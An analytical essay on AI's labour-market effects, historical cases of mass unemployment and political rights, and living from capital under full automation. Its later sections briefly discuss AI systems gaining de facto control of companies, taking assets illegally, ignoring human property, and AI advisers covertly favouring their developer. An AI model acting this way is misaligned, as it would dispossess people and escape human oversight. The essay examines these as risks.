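In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, a group many people expected AI to hurt. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

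This is compatible with the Stanford result because the comparison groups differ. If employers hire ten fewer junior programmers and those ten graduates become teachers, employment in exposed occupations lags employment in other occupations, but graduate unemployment stays the same. Fairlie and Wu would also miss any harm AI did equally to older graduates. Finding no statistically significant rise means only that the survey could not distinguish any rise from chance.

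Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years, partly because they think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. But if AI had already made it harder for graduates to find work in the summers of 2024 and 2025, then 2026 would look normal by comparison. That may have happened, since the Stanford gap had reached 15% by July 2025. The Stanford data could instead overstate AI's effect, because exposed and less exposed young workers were already diverging in some respects before generative AI was widely used.

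Researchers also measure exposure differently. Older scores estimate which tasks AI could do, and some predate ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. Across 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, they found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, found that employment changed while base pay has so far held up. Age may explain part of the difference, because a fall in hiring confined to people under 26 would barely change an occupation's total employment.

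Interest rates are the most serious rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage companies from expanding. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a correlation of 0.57 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its rise in unemployment from 2022 to 2025, but a simple correlation cannot separate the two causes. Computing jobs were at the extreme end of this pattern. However, technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap.

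In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, tried to separate the effects of AI from those of high interest rates by examining which workers have become slower to leave unemployment. High interest rates should affect most kinds of workers, while AI should mainly affect those in exposed occupations. The economists grouped workers by their exposure to AI and by how steadily they had been employed in the past. Between July 2023 and March 2026, the rate of leaving unemployment fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But that group is small and accounts for at most a third of the overall decline. Less exposed workers account for about half.

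The Stanford gap remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. However, it shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but most of the wider slowdown seems to have other causes.

### Forecasts of job loss

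Economists at Goldman Sachs expect the larger effects to come later. In October, the bank's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers during the transition, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank's August 2025 estimate was 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. Both displacement estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so they do not describe a world in which AI can do everything.

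Briggs had earlier estimated that displacing 9% of workers would mean about 15 million people losing their jobs over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 people a month. If each took three months to find new work, about 375,000 of them would be unemployed at any time, roughly 0.2% of the workforce. If a third instead lost their jobs in a single year, 5 million people would be looking for work when few companies were hiring.

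Briggs thinks job losses are likely to bunch in this way. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point rise in national unemployment. One explanation is that companies put off reorganising while business is good, then use a downturn to lay off people in their less productive areas. Automation would then make recessions worse.

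Four recessions support the pattern, though that is a small sample. Until another recession comes, low layoffs are consistent with both Goldman's forecast and the view that AI will displace few people. Goldman expects hiring and layoffs to stay low for about another year and AI displacement to have a larger impact after that, but it does not predict a recession in 2027.

The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, has projected that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. Changing occupation need not mean prolonged unemployment, and Berger is fairly confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and for longer. He does expect years, and probably decades, of painful changes, with lower wages for some workers and sudden upheaval in particular jobs. His main objection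 to predictions of explosive growth with mass unemployment is that they rarely explain who or what the extra output would be for. That is a good objection if customers live on wages, but a weaker one if the owners of AI can spend the proceeds on more data centres and factories.

The leaders of AI companies have generally predicted faster change. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends more than three years from now, but unemployment would have to more than double to reach even 10%. Amodei has since suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people may all work on the remaining 10%. Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected more people to have lost their jobs to AI by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips,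 calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

Forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Job losses, by contrast, have come later than Altman, at least, expected. Predicting job losses from AI's abilities requires an estimate of how long companies take to reorganise, and so far they have taken longer than those abilities alone would suggest.

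### From today's labour market to full automation

All of this evidence comes from an economy in which people who cannot get one kind of job can usually look for another. A graduate who fails to find work in marketing can train as an electrician, because AI cannot yet wire a house. Full automation would leave workers without a less exposed occupation to move to, and researchers without a comparison group. If AI reduced employment equally in every occupation, the gap that the Stanford researchers measure would close, even though fewer people had jobs.

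Employment figures are also a poor measure of how far people depend on AI. In Restrepo's model, unemployment could stay at 4% after AGI even as nearly all income went to the owners of capital. Years of steady employment also wouldn't rule out the abrupt fall in pay that can happen in his jagged transition.

So far experienced workers have been largely unaffected, and the rest of the economy has been adding jobs while white-collar employment shrinks. It would be a warning sign if experienced workers also began to fall behind, or if people leaving exposed occupations stopped finding work elsewhere during a period of healthy growth, because interest rates and recessions would then be much less plausible explanations.

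## Whether people keep their rights through mass job loss and unrest

Severe unemployment does not by itself cause people to lose their votes or legal rights. South Africa has held competitive elections throughout this century, even though at least a fifth of its workforce has been unemployed and a third is now. The United States stayed a democracy through the Great Depression, while Germany became a dictatorship. But all three economies still needed most of their workers, so these cases are weak evidence about full automation.

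### A test for standing

A constitution may list rights that nobody enforces, so standing depends on what people can do in practice. People have standing under economic stress if elections still change governments, courts enforce ordinary people's property and legal claims, and protest can alter policy. Suppose officials wrongly stop an unemployed machinist's benefit. Even if she remains poor, she has standing if she can recover the money in court, help vote the government out, and march outside the ministry without police shooting at her.

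A country can pass one part of this test and fail another. In Britain around 1830, courts protected property reliably, but few people owned any and most could not vote. Crowds may also force a concession from a government they can neither vote out nor sue. They have leverage but not standing, since they might have to riot again to keep the concession.

### Britain's industrial revolution

British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%, according to the estimates Allen uses in *Engels' pause* (2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, with the real wage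 rising by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Gregory Clark disputes that there was a pause, because he estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth. Allen finds neither estimate convincing.

Few workers could vote during these decades. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and most farm labourers could not until 1884. Wages had begun to rise well before then, and Allen explains the recovery without mentioning votes. In his account, new technology raised profits, owners invested much of the money, and eventually there was enough capital per worker for pay to grow in line with output.

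Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of the winter income of farm labourers in the south and east of England. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials.

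Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots by searching newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which could distort this comparison, so the researchers also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type had no clear connection with unrest before the machines spread, but in 1830 riots were much more common in parishes with lighter soil.

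By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, versus about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number probably exaggerates the effect of a single machine, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine may therefore represent several real ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence on how many riots each one caused.

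Machines led to less rioting where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on these smaller groups of parishes.

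The labourers failed most of the test for standing. They could not vote, and the courts defended the farmers' machines against them. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. Protest may still have had some effect. Caprettini and Voth cite research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed, and an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that for decades farmers in the riot areas were slower to adopt new technology and inventors there were slower to patent it. If so, fear of the labourers won them a reprieve, but they gained no right to one.

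### The Great Depression

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Voters had rejected President Herbert Hoover in November 1932, and he left office on schedule. His successor, Franklin Roosevelt, created millions of relief jobs and signed the law establishing old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. The Supreme Court struck down parts of his programme, and the government complied. Protest took longer to work. In July 1932 the army drove thousands of First World War veterans out of their camps in Washington, where they were demanding early payment of a promised bonus. Congress voted in 1936 to pay them.

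Most Americans therefore kept their rights through the Depression. However, Southern states prevented most of their Black citizens from voting, as they had for decades before the Depression. This shows that a country can preserve most people's standing through a crisis while continuing to deny it to others.

Unemployment in Germany was at least as high. From 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes, largely through emergency decrees. The Nazi Party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. In January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, and by that summer Hitler's government had banned every other party and abolished independent trade unions. Germans could no longer change their government. Courts did not protect the government's opponents, and they increasingly failed to protect Jewish citizens and their property.

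Brüning's cuts probably helped the Nazis. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, by Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, compares a thousand districts and a hundred cities across four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis won a larger share of the vote in areas with deeper spending cuts and larger tax increases, and death rates were also higher there. The areas with the worst cuts may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison is informative because all the areas had the same constitution and national parties.

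*Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, a column on the same research (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020), reports that most of these extra Nazi votes associated with austerity came from Brüning's own Centre Party, while the unemployed turned to the communists. The economists suggest that people slightly better off than the unemployed had more to lose from the cuts and turned to the Nazis when their own party did not help them. If AI displaced workers in stages, the people who expected to lose their jobs next might therefore be a greater danger to democracy than those who had already lost theirs, and relief limited to the unemployed would do little for people still in work.

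Germany was an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, by de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, examined elections in many countries between the wars and found that far-right parties gained more votes where the economy had shrunk. The economy's performance over several years mattered, not only its condition at the time of the election. The effect was largest in countries that had a short history of democracy, had electoral rules that let small parties into parliament easily, and had lost the First World War. Germany met all three conditions and the United States met none. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists conclude that the danger is greatest where governments let a depression persist.

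Automation can also change votes without a depression. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that American areas more exposed to industrial robots swung further towards Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. The estimate is uncertain because areas with many robots had also lost factory work for other reasons. But if the finding is right, displaced workers and their neighbours helped to change the government through an ordinary election, as the test for standing requires.

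### South Africa since 1994

South Africa is the best available case of lasting job loss in a democracy. Its official unemployment rate was 20% in 1994, the year apartheid ended, and 21.5% in 2008, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa’s 30-year employment disaster* (2024). Daily Maverick (2023) found that it had not been below 20% since 2000. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 33.7%, with 8.6 million people unemployed and 16.8 million employed, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Another 4.6 million were available for work but not looking, or looking but not available. Including them would raise the rate to about 44%.

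Elections still change who governs in South Africa. The African National Congress (ANC) has led every national government since 1994, but it lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 with 40.18% of the vote. Xinhua's *South Africa's ANC remains largest party despite vote decline* (2026) reports that it won 30.76% in the local elections of November 2026, down from 45.59% five years earlier. Steyn (2026), in *South Africa*, counts 54 of 213 municipal councils under ANC control, down from 122 after the previous election. Turnout rose from 46% to 52%, so unemployment has not made voters give up on elections. Many of them were angry about more immediate problems than jobs. allAfrica's *South Africa's ANC Hit by Worst-Ever Performance in Local Elections* (2026) reports that voters blamed the party for water and electricity shortages.

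The courts have a more mixed record. About 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to people with little or no income. In January 2025, after two campaign groups sued, a High Court judge found several of the grant's eligibility and application rules unconstitutional. The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living and increase the grant over time. The government appealed. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal judges heard the case on 25 August and had not ruled by 25 November.

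Poor people can therefore take the state to court and win, but almost two years later they are still waiting for the ruling to take effect. Many never receive the grant. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the campaigners told the appeal court that the databases used to check applicants had a 33% error rate, which wrongly excluded people, and that officials rejected 99% of appeals. These figures come from one side in the lawsuit.

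The grant is also insecure because Parliament funds it year by year. The government has extended it to March 2028 while it prepares a permanent policy, but the Treasury doubts that the country can afford one. Paying R370 a month to 8 million people costs about R36 billion a year. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned at the appeal hearing that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion. Even if a court orders the government to pay, somebody must still produce and pay tax on enough income to fund the grant.

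Protest appears to have helped restore South Africa's social relief grant in 2021. In July of that year, more than 300 people died in riots and looting that followed the imprisonment of former president Jacob Zuma. About two weeks later, President Cyril Ramaphosa brought the grant back at R350 a month (DispatchLIVE, *Government brings back R350 social relief grant in wake of looting*, 2021). He also opened it to unemployed caregivers who already received child support (SAnews, *President announces relief package for the vulnerable*). The timing suggests that the riots hastened his decision, but does not prove that they caused it. The grant had lapsed earlier that year, and civil society groups had been calling for its return (IOL, *Ramaphosa announces a string of social relief measures*). The riots also followed a politician's imprisonment and were not a campaign for income support.

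The grant has since risen by only R20, much less than prices. South Africans without work can still vote and sue, but neither has brought them more than a very small income.

### Why standing survived in some countries

People seem more likely to keep their rights through mass job loss when those rights are long established. The United States had been holding elections for well over a century when the Depression began, while Germany's republic was only 14 years old when it fell. South Africa fits this pattern less well. It held its first fully democratic election in 1994, has no minimum vote share for entering parliament, and has had mass unemployment for decades. It resembles the countries that de Bromhead and colleagues found most vulnerable in all these ways, yet its ruling party still loses votes and accepts the results.

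One possible reason is that South African unemployment rose slowly, from 20% to 33.7% over 32 years, while American unemployment rose from about 3% to about 25% in four. A slow rise gives families and governments more time to adjust, and fewer people at any one time have just lost a secure position. But speed cannot explain why the United States and Germany diverged, since job losses were rapid in both.

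Relief is a better explanation of that difference. Germany's government cut spending as unemployment rose, whereas Americans elected one that expanded relief. But relief does not reliably prevent unrest. England's Poor Laws already supported destitute labourers when riots broke out in 1830. The outcome probably depends on whether people who are losing their livelihood believe that an ordinary election could bring them help. American voters in 1932 had good reason to believe this. English farm labourers had no vote, and many Germans had watched successive governments rule by decree while conditions got worse.

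The loyalty of soldiers and police can help or harm ordinary people. British soldiers restored order for a Parliament that labourers had no part in choosing. American soldiers cleared the veterans' camps on Hoover's orders, and less than a year later they served Roosevelt, who had defeated him. The German army did not defend the republic against Hitler. An obedient army protects whoever controls the government, so ordinary people benefit from its obedience only while they can replace that government.

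### Economies that still needed workers

The main objection to all this evidence is that most production in these countries still required human labour. South Africa's 16.8 million workers produce its goods, pay much of its tax and can strike. They are often related to the unemployed and vote for the same parties. A government that wanted to abolish elections would have to confront both groups at once. Under full automation, nobody could defend the unemployed by refusing to work.

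In Allen's account, Britain's low wages eventually rose because investment gave each worker more capital to work with. In Restrepo's model, extra compute after AGI does not raise wages in this way, so output might keep growing faster than pay indefinitely. Displaced workers would also have no equivalent of England's manufacturing towns to move to for work.

Still, rights did not always depend on economic usefulness in these cases. German workers were in short supply by the late 1930s, yet they could not vote, strike or form independent unions. By contrast, millions of Americans and South Africans kept the right to vote while unemployed. Laws that apply to everyone can protect people who have little leverage of their own, at least while many other people rely on the same laws and have the power to defend them.

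These cases show at most that a democracy can survive with a quarter to a third of its workforce unemployed for several years, and with at least a fifth unemployed for more than a quarter of a century. That is more severe than many forecasts for AI. Dario Amodei's prediction of 10–20% unemployment, for example, would leave the US unemployment rate below its 1933 level. If AI caused unemployment on that scale and governments provided relief, Americans would have fairly good historical grounds to expect to keep their rights. No country has gone even a year with nine tenths of its adults having no prospect of paid work, so it is unknown whether elections and courts would last under those conditions.

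If most people lost their jobs, they could not live on relief funded by taxes on other people's wages, because there would be few wages to tax. Their income would have to come from capital, either by taxing its owners or by owning some themselves. In 1830, English labourers who could still graze a cow on common land seem to have been less likely to riot when they lost their winter work to machines.

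## Living from capital instead of wages

Many retired people already live without wages, on dividends, rent and pension funds. If AI systems did all the work, everyone might live this way, and people who owned enough chips, factories and land would have little reason to mind if nobody hired them. But people would need to own enough capital before wages stopped supporting them, and about half of Americans own too little. The returns would also have to reach them, someone would have to enforce their ownership, and they would have to invest well enough to keep what they had.

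### Hammers and hands

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy.

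Trammell and Patel's argument depends on whether capital and labour are complements or substitutes. They are complements here if adding capital lowers the return on each unit so much that the owners' share of income falls, and substitutes if that share rises. Hammers and hands are complements, since a carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. If the owners dig until there is ten times as much water, and the price falls to a twentieth, their total income halves and everyone who buys water gains. In the same way, when the rich accumulated machines, returns fell and wages rose.

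Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. An elasticity below one means the two are complements. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and capital per worker rises tenfold with no change in technology. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6%, but if it is 2, the share rises to about 68%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports a low value for the United States. In practice, capital's share did not collapse, because inventions kept allowing each worker to use more machines.

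Robots that can do everything hands do would remove this limit, because each new robot could operate the extra hammers. Edhan and Hellman call AI "artificial labour" because it does workers' tasks, yet people can own and accumulate it. Nobody can accumulate human labour this way because each person has only one brain, which keeps wages spread fairly widely across people.

No industry has reached this point. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital receives only about 50% of the value once one counts the human work that went into the machines and parts.

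In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share would ever reach 100% and argues that it might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. For capital to outgrow wages forever, one more machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and leave a high enough return for people to save instead of spend. Rapid progress makes this harder, because last year's chips lose value when better ones appear. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new chip must earn 33% a year no matter how many already exist.

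Albrecht thinks labour's share could also reach zero if machines became perfect substitutes for people, because labour would then be worthless. But in Restrepo's model, fully replaceable workers still earn a wage, so their share disappears only if compute keeps growing. This makes Albrecht's question about endless growth more important. His argument against a labour share of exactly zero is convincing, but it is less reassuring for people who own nothing, since a capital share of 70% would still cut labour's share to 30%, about half its historical level.

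Obsolescence also reduces how much owners can spend. Someone with $100,000 of chips that rent for $33,000 a year would have to reinvest $30,000 of that to maintain the holding's value, leaving $3,000 to live on.

### Who would own the capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. In 2023, the richest 1% held 54% of the public shares owned by households, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half of the population held 1%.

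If all American income were distributed in proportion to these shareholdings, the average person in the poorer half would receive a fiftieth of the national average. Income per head would have to grow fiftyfold before that person received what the average American receives today, and people who owned no shares would still receive nothing.

Home ownership would probably not make up the difference. Housing is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house does not help anyone make chips or robots. The land under it may not be worth much either. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land could become valuable if solar farms and factories covered much of the world, though they expect that to take a long time.

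Owning AI software might not provide a lasting income either. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect software to earn a large share of income at first and almost none eventually. Companies can copy a program onto every machine they have, so the amount of physical equipment, such as chips and robots, would limit production, and the owners of that equipment would receive nearly all the income.

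Inequality could then keep growing. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest national figure they find on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But small differences in returns compound. If a rich family's wealth grows by 7% a year and a poorer family's by 5%, the ratio between their fortunes grows by a factor of about 2.6 in 50 years. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also treats lasting differences in returns as the cause of extreme fortunes, and researchers have documented such differences in real data.

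The rich earn higher returns partly because some investments are open only to large investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, whose value small investors cannot easily judge. Extreme inequality could exclude small investors further, since a company would gain little by selling shares to the public if a few people owned nearly all the money. AI might instead narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings and assess private companies, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would disappear.

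Children would start with whatever their parents gave them. Today someone who inherits nothing can save part of their wages, but without wages they would have nothing to invest. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which people who start with capital stay extremely rich forever and everyone else stays poor.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, investors would have less reason to send them to countries with plentiful labour. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would then continue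 to have about a tenth of its income per person.

Mineral wealth would help some poor countries, but all natural resources together earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Inequality between countries is harder to solve than inequality within a rich country, because the people without capital cannot vote for the governments that could tax its owners.

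### Old owners and new kinds of capital

People who own capital today might not own the capital that matters after AGI. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the productive capital, controlled politics and had money to invest in factories and railways. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they went from dominating society to having a minor role, often without violence.

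Millidge argues that landlords did not capture the profits of industry because the most profitable capital was of a new kind. Landlords could roughly predict what a field would yield, so they could take nearly everything a tenant produced above subsistence as rent. They could not judge what a cotton mill would earn on the same plot, so an industrialist could rent land at the market price, keep the profits and use them to build a second mill. After AGI, the equivalent of mills might be computing power, AI systems or assets nobody has thought of yet.

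One reply is that people can now own a little of everything through index funds, while few aristocrats could have bought anything comparable. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its investors gain whichever of those companies grows. Fortune (2025) reports that ten companies made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that technology companies produced an outsized share of that year's gains. The article presents this as a danger because index funds direct money to companies that are already large, but it also means that ordinary savers with such funds owned the fastest-growing companies.

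Funds work less well when the winners are new companies, because an index of public companies leaves out startups, which may do much of their growing before they go public. Savers can own part of some startups indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do through its stake in OpenAI. But Millidge notes that a very profitable young company may need so little outside money that its founders need to sell hardly any of their shares. Funds would probably let savers share in much of the growth, but not all.

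Millidge argues that even if newcomers capture only a small share of growth, their gains eventually matter because they reinvest them. How long this takes depends on the size of that share. If newcomers received 1% of the growth each time the economy doubled, the original owners would still hold 99.5% after one doubling. They would not fall to half until about the 138th, when the economy would be about 10^41 times its original size. Physical limits would probably have stopped growth long before then. If newcomers instead received half the growth, the original owners would hold 42% after three doublings. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value today, but the argument for rapid dilution depends on this estimate, and Millidge offers no measurement to support it.

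But the aristocrats lost ground to other people. If a new AI company makes its founders rich at the expense of everyone with a pension, wealth becomes more concentrated, but humans still own it. AI systems cannot legally own anything today, so humanity's share can shrink only if that changes, or if the systems control companies so completely that the owners' legal title means little.

Millidge thinks the second could happen first. Shareholders already know much less than managers do and can do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and better informed, and could coordinate more easily. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues replies that today's shareholders profit from companies they barely understand, and expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders too. Owners can receive dividends without understanding the business,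 but they receive them because managers want to pay them or have to. Under full automation, payment would depend on how AI managers behaved and who could make them obey the law.

### Who would enforce ownership

Ownership of shares or a house is now usually recorded in a database that a company or government maintains. If someone deletes the record, the owner needs a court to order it restored and officials willing to carry out the order. Under full automation, AI systems might keep the records, decide the disputes and operate the police's equipment. Whoever controlled those systems could decide whether ownership claims were enforced, so an economic model that assumes secure property also makes strong assumptions about who holds power.

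In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's scenario. The world must continue to support human life, people must remain the main owners of capital, and they must invest sensibly even though AI systems can outthink them. Private property must also be respected forever, even when it includes whole galaxies. Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all of these conditions held, but he objects that a world with such capable AI systems probably would not meet them.

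He quotes several writers who share this doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocks people who accept that their labour will lose its value but assume their shares in AI companies never will.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether groups keep their property after losing power. English landowners lost their dominance during industrialisation, but courts continued to protect their estates, probably in part because factory owners relied on the same courts. Jewish citizens in Nazi Germany, by contrast, lost legal protection for their property along with their political power. Mowshowitz thinks wealthy but otherwise powerless groups have often lost their property.

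Even friendly governments might not fully respect private property. Trammell and Patel favour high and progressive taxes on capital, which Mowshowitz describes as the "nice" way of not respecting private property. Such a tax might help people who own no shares, but it shows that living from capital depends on political decisions, as living on public benefits does. One difference is that a shareholder can sue over a stolen share under existing law, while someone who depends on a benefit may have no claim once parliament abolishes it.

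### Investing without wages to fall back on

Someone who lives only on capital cannot rebuild lost savings from wages as a worker can, so a single fraud, failed investment or spending spree could leave them and their descendants with nothing. Trammell and Patel expect families to respond by putting more wealth into trusts, which can pay an income to heirs while stopping them from spending the capital.

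Investors who stake too much of their wealth can lose money in the long run, even on investments with a good average return. Consider repeated bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, where the investor wins or loses the amount staked. Someone who bets a fifth of their wealth on heads each time can expect it to grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. If they bet half, it shrinks by about 3% per bet, because losses leave them with less to bet. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake, recommends a fifth in this case. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to people who invest in roughly this way.

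AI advisers could tell everyone how to live from capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that superhuman AI could invest people's money for them, unless misaligned systems sabotaged this. It also predicts that only a small fraction of people will own significant capital. Good advice would therefore make up for a lack of investing skill only for people who had money and an adviser they could trust. That trust would be hard to establish, because someone who cannot judge investments may not be able to tell whether the adviser is favouring its developer or another AI system.

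People would also have to decide what they were investing for. Trammell and Patel advise anyone outside the very rich who wants a significant share of future wealth to take unusually large risks, but warn that most who do so will go bust. Someone who only wants a secure income should avoid such risks and accept that others will become richer.

### When AI systems also own capital

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which people and AI systems each accumulate capital. Companies might hand financial decisions to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. The systems might also gain legal rights, act through human intermediaries, or take assets illegally. As long as they respected human property, people would still own machines, work and trade, but the AI-owned part of the economy would grow faster and its share of capital would approach 100%. In their equations, AI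 systems that own capital affect a country just as foreign owners do, because both receive income that leaves its population.

People could become richer while their share of total capital shrinks. This would happen, for example, if they started with 99 units of capital growing at 5% a year and AI systems started with 1 unit growing at 10%.

| Year | People's capital | AI systems' capital | People's share |
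|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 91% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 13,781 | 49% |
| 150 | 149,290 | 1,617,718 | 8% |
| 200 | 1,711,967 | 189,905,276 | 0.9% |

After 100 years, people would be about 130 times richer and own just under half of all capital. Their share would fall slowly at first, so the arrangement might look stable after 50 years, but after 150 years they would own 8%.

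This can happen even if AI systems are no better at investing than people. Both might earn 10%, with people spending half their income and AI systems reinvesting all of theirs. If people spent only a tenth of their income, their capital would grow at 9%, and AI systems would need about 500 years to own half. But people would have to live much more modestly than they could afford, and anyone who refused would reduce humanity's share. These growth rates also cannot last forever on a finite planet.

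Growiec and colleagues point out that the two economies might eventually compete for energy, land and minerals. AI systems with enough power could then ignore human property and set people's incomes at any level, including zero. In the table, the side more able to do this would also be the one whose share was growing.

### A large income or a large share

Mowshowitz argues that people should care mainly about how much they have, not how much others have. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing even if other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and considers that degree of inequality unacceptable in itself.

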